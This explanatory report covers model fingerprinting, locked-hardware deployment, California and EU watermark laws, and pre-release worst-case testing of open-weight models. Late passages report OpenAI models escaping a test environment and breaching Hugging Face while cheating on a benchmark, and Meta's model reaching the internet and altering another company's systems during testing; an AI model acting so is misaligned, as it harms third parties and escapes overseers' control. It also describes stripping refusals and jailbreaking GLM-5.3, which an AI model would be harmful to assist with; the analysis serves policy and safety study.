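With 1,024 prompts and three candidates each, at most about 341 matches would occur by chance on average. Requiring 400 matches keeps the false positive rate below about 0.12%, and the owner can still recognise a model that has forgotten 60% of its fingerprints. With ten prompts and a threshold of five, the formula gives only a useless upper bound of 57% on the false positive rate.

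Owners also need many fingerprints because each test may reveal its prompts to the service, which can then block them. Nasery and colleagues assume that in the worst case each fingerprint works only once.

### 24,576 fingerprints in one model

Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 fingerprints in Llama-3.1-8B, enough for 24 separate tests with 1,024 prompts each. They found no significant drop in its score on OpenLLM, a set of standard benchmarks. An older method that pairs English prompts with random responses caused a significant drop after 256 fingerprints.

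They then fine-tuned fingerprinted models on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. More than 60% of fingerprints survived in a model that started with 8,192. With 1,024, 77% survived, compared with 9% for the older method. Leaving out the measures that protect the model's other abilities raised survival to 97% but lowered the benchmark score from 61.1 to 58.0, so an owner has to choose between a more durable fingerprint and a better model.

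Owners can also give each customer a copy with a different set of fingerprints, so that a leaked copy can be traced. Customers might compare their copies to avoid being identified, so the team put each fingerprint in a random selection of copies. In tests with 2,048 copies and three customers working together, the owner could nearly always identify at least one of the three if each copy had about 500 fingerprints. Like separate watermark keys, this method works only for private copies.

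### Later tests disagree

Three other teams tested these planted pairs against their own methods. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at a leading machine learning conference in 2026, has the broadest evaluation, covering 25 ordinary ways of deploying a model. *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *From Bits to Beliefs* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) each compare six methods. The table shows how the planted pairs performed after fine-tuning.

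| Test | Model | Result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Nasery and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 77% of 1,024 pairs survived |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Three models | Detected in 1 of 18 combinations of model and training |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Detected in none of 4 |
| Hong and colleagues | Llama3-8B | 81–84% success, down from 88% |
| Hong and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | About 9% success, down from 10% |

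The results differ too much to be due to chance. Nasery and colleagues fingerprinted a base model, while Gloaguen and colleagues used models already trained to follow instructions. The teams probably also differed in how strongly they trained the pairs into the models. On Qwen3-8B, the pairs had mostly failed before anyone changed the model. An owner would have to test whether the pairs survive in its own model before relying on any published figure.

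Other ordinary changes also made fingerprints harder to detect. In Sun and colleagues' tests, a short system prompt hid the planted pairs in 11 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. Hong and colleagues found that merging a fingerprinted model with another reduced the fingerprint's success rate to between 0 and 4%.

Gloaguen and colleagues propose replacing the secret pairs with a watermark that appears only when the model writes about one subject or in one language, such as French. To detect it, the owner asks 1,000 ordinary questions in French and analyses all the answers together, for about $0.20. The method passed every test on all three models. But when Sun and colleagues tried it with mathematics, it failed after three of four rounds of fine-tuning. As with computer code, the signal in mathematical text was probably weaker from the start.

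The French version has a different problem, which is that it worsens the model's French writing. Hwang, Nasery and colleagues recreated it on Llama-3.1-8B in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (2026). Accuracy on a French benchmark fell only from 64% to 61%, consistent with the original finding of slight damage. But when the model wrote stories in French, perplexity rose from 4.63 to 28.27, and another language model's rating of the text fell from 7.76 to 3.73. Two of the researchers had helped design the rival planted pairs, but a sixfold rise in perplexity is hard to dismiss for that reason.

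Hwang and colleagues propose a partial fix. Their version favours a marked word only where the original model assigns it almost as high a probability as its top choice. Each answer then provides less evidence, but the owner can compensate by asking more questions. This improved the balance between text quality and detection on several models.

Sun's and Hong's teams each introduced a method that passed all of the team's own robustness tests. Gloaguen's method had also passed all of its developers' tests, so independent tests matter more than these perfect scores. Sun's team trains the model to organise its conclusions in secret patterns of meaning. These patterns passed to a new model trained on 1,000 of the fingerprinted model's answers, only 5% of which were on the chosen subject. The patterns are therefore hard to lose, but a positive result doesn't show whether someone copied the weights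 or only trained on the answers.

A fingerprint can also support a false claim. Hong and colleagues hide the owner's name in a model's answers to 192 ordinary questions, each with two possible answers. They warn that someone who chose the code that links answers to a name after seeing a model's answers could make any model appear to carry their own name. Owners therefore need to register the code with a trusted timestamp before release. Gloaguen and colleagues add that a legal claim would usually need other evidence, such as training records.

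### Weights that only approved hardware can read

Planted fingerprints leave the weights readable, so at best they reveal misuse. Trusted execution keeps the weights encrypted until they are inside a protected part of a processor, whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. Removing the check no longer helps, because it leaves only an encrypted file.

Before it releases the decryption key, the supplier needs proof of what software the machine is running. This proof is called attestation. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes how it works in the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard from the company OPAQUE:

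1. The program that will run the model asks a key server for a single-use challenge.
2. The processor measures the program and signs the result together with the challenge. The graphics processor may have to do the same.
3. The key server checks that the signatures are valid and recent, that nobody has revoked the chip's certificate, and that the software and hardware meet the supplier's conditions.
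4. If everything matches, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only this program can open.

The supplier can also withdraw access. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique told Pogorelec that the standard "protects the model from the customer". Cheng and colleagues wrote that suitable graphics processors were not yet available, but OPAQUE has now run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100.

The public demonstration proves less, because it uses synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. Its 91 checks test the standard's logic but do not include the cryptographic check of the graphics processor. A more basic limit is that someone who extracts a signing key from a chip can produce signatures that look genuine. Researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips. The risk is greater on a customer's premises than in a supplier's data centre, because the customer has physical access to the machine.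 One successful attack could also permanently release readable weights.

### Gemini on a customer's own server

Google already delivers its closed Gemini models this way. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, they can run on a customer's own hardware, inside confidential virtual machines (protected environments with encrypted memory). The customer's programs reach the model over the local network, and the data stay on site. Attestation confirms the approved software is running. SC Media reported that Google had also released an air-gapped version, which has no connection to outside networks, and that early users included Singapore's government technology agency.

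The supplier keeps control of the software but sees little of how customers use it. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the product includes tools for detecting harmful content and gives customers audit logs. Google says customers can use these logs to monitor all traffic entering and leaving the system. A supplier could build a token counter into the approved software and bill by use without reading any prompts. A connected machine could report the count automatically, but someone would have to collect it from an air-gapped one.

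Trusted execution can therefore let a supplier control how a model is used without monitoring its use. The supplier can install a filter that the customer can't remove, yet never learn what the filter blocked. The supplier also can't compare requests across many customers, which Anthropic considers necessary for finding some kinds of misuse. The customer has the logs, and would have to check its own staff's requests for misuse.

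The same separation is possible in the cloud. In *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, Kerner (2026) reports that the AI company Cohere uses confidential computing to hide customers' data from itself. Cohere plans to publish the software that serves the model so that independent auditors can confirm it doesn't log or export data. A developer may find a model hosted this way no easier to monitor than one on a customer's premises.

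### Local, but not open-weight

Permission tokens and locked hardware both work only if the user can't read the weights. Gemini on a customer's server therefore runs locally but isn't an open-weight model. In OML, open access means that people can obtain and run the file, which is less than most users of open weights expect.

Researchers lose the most because they can't inspect the weights, compare them with those of a suspected parent model or search them for a backdoor. They can test the model only by its answers. Customers may still be able to adapt the model, since NVIDIA mentions encrypted fine-tuning data, but only as far as the supplier's software allows. Customers also lose the assurance that nobody can change or retire a model they depend on.

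The effect on privacy depends on the design. If every prompt needs a token, the owner can see when and how often someone uses the model, even if the text stays secret. An on-premises machine can keep the text and the usage records inside the building, but customers have to trust software they may not be able to inspect.

The air-gapped version still works offline, but only for organisations that can house the equipment, so it can't replace a model on a laptop or a farmer's phone. Google Cloud lists six 2,800-watt power supplies for the certified machine that runs the connected version, and doesn't support other hardware.

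Many businesses may not mind these losses. Chirag Dekate, an analyst at Gartner, told TechTarget that companies avoiding the cloud for security, privacy or cost reasons had been limited to open models such as Llama and DeepSeek. A hospital that chose Llama just so it could keep patient records on site may never have wanted to change the weights. A locked model gives such a customer local data, complete logs and a filter that staff can't switch off, but it doesn't stop an employee from running an open-weight model on a laptop.

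## Laws that expect marks to survive in released models

Lawmakers in California and the European Union want a hidden mark to stay with each AI-generated image or recording. Their rules also cover open-weight models, whose users can change both the software and the weights. Locked hardware, by contrast, keeps a supplier's filter in place because customers can't change the software.

### California's rules after three bills

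The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), SB 942, was due to take effect in January 2026. AB 853 delayed it to August 2, 2026 and added duties for platforms. SB 1000 then rewrote many of the rules on September 30 and took effect immediately. The table compares the rules before and after SB 1000, using the text of that bill hosted by CalMatters (2026).

| Rule | From August 2, 2026 | Since September 30, 2026 |
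|---|---|---|
| Who must mark content | Producers of publicly accessible systems with over 1 million monthly visitors or users | Producers of any publicly accessible system |
| What a developer must do when it licenses the system | Require by contract that the licensee keep the marking capability | Notify the licensee of its duties under the Act |
| What a developer must do on learning that a licensee disabled the marking | Revoke the licence within 96 hours | Terminate the licence or send a notice within 72 hours |
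| Visible label | Developer must offer users the option | No longer required |

Both versions require marks in images, video and audio but not in text. The marking rule therefore does not cover an employee's chat model if it only writes text, but the developer of an image generator on the same laptop may have to comply.

The hidden mark must include the developer's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", but all these requirements apply only as far as is technically feasible. Developers must also offer a free tool that reads the marks, or direct users to someone else's.

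The law no longer has a user threshold, which nobody could check for open-weight models. Neither the developer nor the state could have told from download counts whether an image generator had a million users a month, but anyone can see whether it is publicly accessible. Without the threshold, the law also covers hobbyists. The Build's *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, a commentary on the August draft, points out that someone who publishes a modified image model takes on the same duties as a large company if a Californian can download it.

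### One licensee, seven days

Suppose a developer releases an image model that marks its output. A design studio removes the marking step and offers the altered model to its own customers. At noon on Monday, a former employee of the studio emails the developer proof.

The developer now knows that an identifiable licensee has altered the system, and has until noon on Thursday to terminate the studio's licence or notify the studio of the breach. If the studio receives a notice at noon on Thursday, it has 96 hours, until noon on Monday, to restore the marking or stop using and offering the model. It must also tell the developer which it did. If the studio doesn't reply, or admits that it did neither, the developer must report the studio to California's Attorney General. Under the August rules, the developer would have had to revoke the licence by noon on Friday, even if the studio was willing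 to fix the problem.

All of this depends on the email, because the developer can't tell from the studio's images that the model was altered. The verification tool looks for marks, and it finds none in an image from the altered model, just as it finds none in a holiday photo or a picture from a model that never added them.

Marks can also be lost without anyone intending to remove them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of SB 1000, notes that screenshots and file compression can strip watermarks fairly easily. WITNESS (2026), a group that helps people document events on video, adds that Content Credentials, the main format for signed provenance records, are tied to a file's exact bytes, so cropping an image is enough to break the link. Proving that an unmarked image came from the developer's model therefore doesn't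 show that a licensee altered the system.

Sometimes the developer can find the altered model but not the person behind it, for instance when a pseudonymous account uploads it. The duty covers only identifiable licensees, and under SB 1000 developers don't have to monitor or investigate what licensees do. This gives developers a reason not to search for altered copies, since searching may create duties that a competitor who doesn't search would avoid. To enforce the rule, the Attorney General would have to prove what the developer knew, probably from the developer's emails.

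A monitoring duty would be hard to justify because no developer could fulfil it for copies on other people's machines, and attempts to do so would favour hosted or locked models. In June comments quoted by the committee, the trade group TechNet objected that the bill made developers police their customers. It wanted licensees to answer for their own compliance. The final version partly does this, because a licensee who receives a notice must itself fix the system or stop using it, and any violator of the Act can face a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation.

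### What Hugging Face will have to know

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) also regulates sites that offer model weights or source code for download. From January 1, 2027, these sites must not knowingly make available a generative AI system that doesn't place the required marks. The rule has no size threshold, and SB 1000 left it unchanged. Because the marking section doesn't cover text, the rule appears to let platforms keep hosting text-only models.

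The Build predicts that platforms will respond with automatic filters, blocks on Californian visitors, or a demand that uploaders vouch for their models. That is plausible for a site as large as Hugging Face, which can't assess each repository by hand. Much will depend on the word "knowingly". If an uploader advertises that a model's watermark has been removed and someone reports the model, the platform can hardly deny knowing. An uploader who removes the mark without mentioning it is much less likely to be caught, unless someone runs the model and checks its images.

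This could help with the pseudonymous uploader. The developer can't send a notice to an unknown person, but it can report the repository to the platform, which can take it down without learning who owns the account.

Large social networks, search engines and file-sharing sites get related duties on the same day. They must detect standard provenance data in what they distribute, show it to users and, where feasible, avoid knowingly stripping it. This makes existing marks more useful to the public, but the sites cannot detect provenance data in an image that never had any.

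### Should a developer have to end a licence?

In June 2026, when SB 1000 would still have required developers to terminate licences, GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model company Black Forest Labs opposed that requirement. They argued that open-source licences are "perpetual and irrevocable" by design, which is why people can safely build on each other's work, and that forcing developers to revoke them would create uncertainty for every downstream project. They also considered termination unnecessary because the Act already applies directly to anyone who modifies and deploys an AI system.

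In August, WITNESS defended compulsory termination, arguing that ending the licence is the only way to stop a licensee who has removed the marking from continuing without consequence. It also warned that if some AI images are marked and others that look the same are not, viewers will learn to distrust the marks altogether.

Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, disputes the coalition's account of open-source licences. Kühn writes for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, and argues that there is no real conflict because no widely used generative AI system is truly free software. The MIT licence also lets people add their own terms when they pass the work on. The GPL, a copyleft licence, ends automatically for anyone who breaks it.

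The first of these points depends on a strict definition of free software. Black Forest Labs has released image-model weights under Apache 2.0, and a developer that does this has a practical problem with revocation whether or not the model meets Kühn's standard. Kühn's point about the GPL is legally stronger but not very reassuring, because the GPL requires people to stop distributing the work if the law and the licence conflict.

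The enacted version mostly resolves the dispute in the coalition's favour. A developer with an irrevocable licence can choose to send a notice, and the statute itself then requires the licensee to fix the system or stop. The law leaves out the compulsory termination that WITNESS wanted, but the notice procedure still gives a non-compliant licensee a deadline and involves the Attorney General.

The Build objects that a mark can't be extraordinarily difficult to remove when the user controls the weights. Unless the words "technically feasible" excuse open-weight models from that standard, nobody can lawfully publish an open-weight image generator in California. The words probably do excuse them, since they come at the start of SB 1000's whole marking duty. But a developer still has to guess how durable a mark the state will consider feasible, and the experiments on text watermarks show how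 much durability can depend on what users do after release.

### The EU marks text as well

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form machines can detect. The mark must be robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. HSF Kramer's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that providers must add the hidden mark, while deployers, the organisations that use a system, must visibly label deepfakes and some published text on matters of public interest.

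The duty applies from August 2, 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in May to give systems already on the market until December 2 to add the hidden marks.

The Act exempts many open-source AI systems from its other rules but not from Article 50, so an open-source image application still needs marks. Weights alone are usually a model, not a system, because they lack parts such as a user interface. If a developer releases only weights, the marking duty falls mainly on whoever builds them into a product. The design studio would be responsible for the mark if it offered its altered application in the EU, and Article 50 wouldn't require the original developer to end its licence.

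A code of practice sets out how to comply. Its first draft suggested that open-weight models carry marks encoded in their weights during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. Agence Europe's *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers* reported a softer second draft in March. The final code, published on June 10, is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* explains that its commitments apply to systems. Providers who release a model separately may join, and the code encourages them to mark content at the model level.

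GitHub's coalition preferred this approach to California's draft because, it said, the code accepts that open-source developers can simply describe good practice in their documentation. That is realistic, given developers' limited control after release. It also means that a company can download unmarked weights and run them on its own server, and the output will have no mark unless the company adds one.

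Text is the hardest kind of content to mark reliably. Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes a draft that let providers use logging where neither metadata nor watermarks were reliable. Logging works for a hosted provider, but the developer of a local model has no log to consult.

### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

The AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, someone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, a fixed threshold applies instead.

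For full fine-tuning of the same model, computing power is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens. If the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a company would need to train it on about 5 trillion more to cross the threshold. A firm's support tickets might come to 10 million tokens, or 1/500,000 of that amount. By contrast, Cursor estimates that training Composer 2 used about three times as much computing power as training the Kimi base model. That is about nine times the threshold, so Cursor would probably count as a provider in the EU.

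The rule spares thousands of small developers from paperwork, but it is based on how much computing power a modification uses, not how dangerous the result is. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the original, so the person who does it doesn't become a provider of a general-purpose model, while someone who spends months improving a model's French might. A new provider has to document only the modification, so even Cursor wouldn't have to reconstruct Moonshot's training records.

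Open-source providers don't have to prepare the technical documentation, but they still need the copyright policy and the training-data summary. The exemption requires public weights and a licence that allows free use, modification and distribution. Kimi K3's licence probably doesn't qualify, because it adds a condition for large hosting businesses. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

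Each of these rules depends on a different fact, and an authority would have to get it from a different place.

| Rule | Fact that decides it | Where an authority could find it |
|---|---|---|
| California: mark content | Whether the released system adds marks | By running the public version |
| California: act against a licensee | Whether the developer knew who had altered the system | The developer's messages and records |
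| California: don't host unmarked systems | Whether the platform knew | Reports to the platform and its moderation records |
| EU: mark content | Whether the system's output carries a detectable mark | By testing the product, or from its provider |
| EU: duties of modifiers | Share of computing power used in the modification | The modifier's training records, and the original developer's figure |

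An authority can test compliance without anyone's cooperation only for the two marking rules, and only if the system is available to the public. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models. But it first has to know who the providers are, and it may never learn of a company that modifies a model for its own staff.

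## A release decision that assumes no monitoring

Most licence terms and marking rules take effect only after people have downloaded a model. Before release, the developer can still decide not to publish it. In the summer of 2025, when OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, it assumed it could do little about misuse once the weights were public. It therefore tried to find out beforehand how much harm a capable attacker could do with them.

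### Making the attacker's version first

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a new model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker will modify. Their team at OpenAI made modified copies of gpt-oss-120b and kept them private. One copy refused almost nothing, and the team trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

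The team imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. The first is whether such an attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity. The second is whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. Under OpenAI's policy on severe risks, a model reaches the High threshold in biology if it can give novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats. The policy also covers AI that improves itself, but OpenAI left this out because gpt-oss was not close to the threshold.

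OpenAI can offer a hosted model above the threshold if it trusts the safeguards. A month before gpt-oss, it launched ChatGPT Agent, a hosted model that it treated as High in biology. OpenAI could release gpt-oss only if the model's capability was below the threshold.

### What the 2025 tests found

For biology, the team compared its modified gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse. For hacking, it compared the model only with o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so a modified gpt-oss that did no better than o3 was probably below High too.

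| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge of biology | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on creating biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four outside biology tests by the non-profit SecureBio | Similar on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
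| Professional hacking puzzles | Lower | Not tested |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both scored zero without hints | Not tested |

The biology scores rose partly because the modified model no longer refused and partly because it had become more capable. The model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in lab protocols. Extra training in hacking made no clear difference, which Wallace and colleagues attribute to general weaknesses such as poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up on promising approaches too early.

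The scores of zero on the simulated networks support the claim that gpt-oss was below High, because a model that can't finish these exercises lacks skills that a real attack needs. They don't help rank the models, since a slightly better attacker would also have scored zero.

OpenAI had also tried to make the weights themselves safer by cutting some biology-related training data roughly in half. This seems to have had little effect, since the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data OpenAI had not reduced this way.

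OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified model did not reach High, and Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing the model would add little risk. Those conclusions were reasonable given the evidence in August 2025, but they apply to one model, compared with others that are now more than a year old.

### GLM-5.3 a year later

By August 2026, an open-weight developer was worried about its own model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and that only selected security partners had access in the meantime. The journalists Baptista and Chen describe three protections that Z.ai added: software to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks, which is the only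 one of the three that is part of the weights people download.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), published on September 29, reports Anthropic's tests comparing GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to trusted defenders five months earlier because of its hacking ability. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the main scores. On known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. If the attempts were independent, two equally capable models would often differ by that much. On 100 harder tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded.

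In another session, a researcher set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day and gave it less than an hour of attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. This weakness matters most for people who lack the skill to modify a model. Strong refusals would have been a modest obstacle for anyone else, since Vonk estimates that removing them costs about $1,200.

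Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this result, but others also found the model unusually capable. Fasano and colleagues cite a September 17 assessment by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, which ranked GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 trailed the leading models.

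By October 6, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, according to Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and is cited by Blanco (2026) in *GLM-5.3*. This counts against predictions of immediate disaster. It is weaker evidence that no such attack took place, because investigators who find a break-in can rarely tell which model the attacker used.

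### Estimating the worst case

A safety argument that doesn't rely on monitoring depends first on a sound estimate of the most harm someone could do with the model. If the developer tries less hard than a real attacker would to draw out harmful capabilities, the estimate will be too low.

OpenAI used its best training methods, which few attackers could match. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and included no real zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's makers). They also gave the model only basic tools. Most of the biology tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in making a weapon, so they measured the real danger only indirectly.

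Wallace and colleagues estimate that the modified model would solve 75% of the professional hacking puzzles if given 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching downloaded source code for flaws could make that many attempts. On a live system, hundreds of failed attempts might alert the target's security staff, so this part of the argument still relies on monitoring, though by the target rather than the developer.

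A developer can also underestimate its own model. Z.ai writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". Outside testers can correct such a misjudgement only if they get access early enough. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 about three weeks after the planned release of the weights, too late for a bad result to keep them private.

### Comparing the model with what people already have

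The second part of the argument is that a release adds little danger if equally capable models are already available. OpenAI's comparison was cautious in one respect. It probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over other open-weight models, because the team fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but left the others unchanged.

The comparison with o3 is harder to interpret because a provider may ban someone who misuses a hosted model, but can't ban someone who runs gpt-oss on their own machine. Two models with the same score can therefore pose different risks. This also applies to two open-weight models if one is easier to fine-tune or runs on cheaper hardware, because more people can then use it.

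A larger problem arises when every developer makes the same comparison. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 and the best available one scores 50. If each new release adds five points, each developer can truthfully call its contribution small, but the sixth release reaches 80. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

The available models improved quickly in the summer of 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the June model's cyber capabilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. CAISI then found that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.3 followed in August. A developer releasing a model in September could therefore point to much more dangerous alternatives than if it had released the same model in May, even though the model would be no safer.

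American laboratories can often make this argument because their open-weight models tend to trail Chinese ones. NVIDIA released the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra in June 2026. It scored 47.7 on a general index, against 53.9 for the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter*. The lower score makes it less likely that NVIDIA's release added new dangers, but a general index doesn't measure biology or hacking separately. NVIDIA would need to test a modified copy for those skills to make the argument OpenAI made for gpt-oss.

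### Allowing for later tools

The estimate also has to hold for as long as people keep the weights, and people will find better ways to use them. GLM-5.3 is the clearest example. Z.ai announced it about two months after GLM-5.2 and built it from the same base model, yet it more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on exploitation benchmarks. Z.ai attributes every gain to later training. An estimate made for GLM-5.2 in June would have needed to allow for that improvement, at least if attackers could match Z.ai's training.

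OpenAI's additional hacking training had barely helped gpt-oss. The difference may come from the base models, the methods or the amount of computing, and comparing the two cases doesn't show which. But better training and agent software might fix the weaknesses that Wallace and colleagues found, such as poor tool use and time management.

A developer could leave a margin for improvements made after release. If a model becomes dangerous at a 40% success rate on some test, one that scores 15% looks safe, but two later doublings would take it to 60%. To stay below 40% after both, it would have to score below 10% at release. Wallace and colleagues list better tools and further training among the reasons their estimate might be too low, but they don't use these to set a margin. Choosing one with confidence seems hard, since even Z.ai didn't foresee how quickly its own model would improve.

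Some capabilities also become less dangerous with time as defences improve. For example, an exploit for a known browser flaw stops working on computers whose owners have installed the fix. A developer could count on this more in cybersecurity than in biology, because new vaccines take much longer than software updates.

### The July argument over open weights

In July 2026, some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. NVIDIA and 24 other companies responded on July 24 with a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft later counted more than 270 signatories. The list came to include OpenAI, Google, Hugging Face and Ollama.

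The letter concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse". Its best argument is that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to detect and study attacks. NVIDIA adds that defenders respond more slowly if they can't inspect, adapt and run such models on their own machines.

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI models broke out of a test environment that month and breached Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a benchmark. If this was the break-in that Hugging Face's staff investigated with GLM 5.2, an open model helped them respond to an attack by closed models. The case also supports the letter's claim that closed models are not inherently safe.

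The signatories also argue that more people can find flaws in an open model and develop safeguards for it, as with open-source software. The comparison works better for finding flaws than for fixing them, because a safer version of a model helps people who want it but doesn't stop others from keeping the old file.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied for the company in late July that open weights can be riskier than closed ones because developers struggle to add safeguards or see how people use the models, and can't recall them after release. But he opposed banning American businesses from using them, since the people likely to misuse them are mostly not legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for mandatory pre-release testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks.

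Amodei's strongest point against the letter is that wide access does not necessarily favour defenders. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. This is a good reason not to generalise from cybersecurity, where the same model can find a flaw and help repair it. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can benefit defenders.

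Both sides have money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, say scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, with safety rules that protect the largest companies from competitors. Many of the letter's signatories sell the chips, cloud services and software that people use to run open models. The signatories agree with Anthropic on the narrower question of a ban, and a good test could settle part of the remaining disagreement by measuring how much a particular model would help attackers.

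In August, the US government's voluntary safety review apparently left out open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026) calls this a mistake in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, citing Meta's plans as an example. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet and altered another company's systems during cybersecurity testing. Meta planned to release the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy thinks that version should face the same tests.

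OpenAI removed the safeguards from gpt-oss and then tested the model without them. This approach responds to the common objection that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because people can remove them. It is a better response than MacCarthy's, which is that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models.

Mandatory tests would also need consequences for models that fail. MacCarthy wants to ban those models and argues that the government could enforce the ban through platforms such as Hugging Face and through cloud companies. That could keep a dangerous model away from most ordinary users, particularly if it were too large to run on their own machines. It would do much less about a small model that people had already downloaded. Amodei thinks testing would have to be global to work, which would require China's cooperation.

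## What happens to an oversight-based argument when staff hold copies

A company that downloads an open-weight model has to decide whether its staff can use it safely. It may rely on an oversight-based safety argument. That argument is easiest to defend while the model runs on one server, and harder to defend once employees have copies.

### Five premises

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Such a case starts with a broad claim and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hosted assistant whose safeguards are meant to keep novices from causing large-scale harm.

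Clymer and colleagues' case depends on the developer's control of the model. The developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within a month, restricting access if necessary, and to keep the safeguards in place throughout. They support the second promise by noting that nobody outside the developer seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. A user who has the weights on a laptop may have both the motive and the ability.

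A company that runs the model itself takes over the developer's part. Its argument needs five premises:

1. Coverage: all relevant use, meaning use that could cause the harm in question, passes a point where the company can observe it.
2. Identity: the model in use is the one the company approved.
3. Recognition: the records show enough for someone to recognise harm.
4. Response: someone responds in time.
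5. Stopping: the response ends the activity.

If one premise fails for some part of the company's use, the argument fails for that part, however strong the other four are.

### One logged server

Suppose an engineering company with 1,000 employees runs an open-weight coding model on a single inference server, and nobody has a copy anywhere else. A gateway stores each prompt and answer with the caller's name and a hash of the weights.

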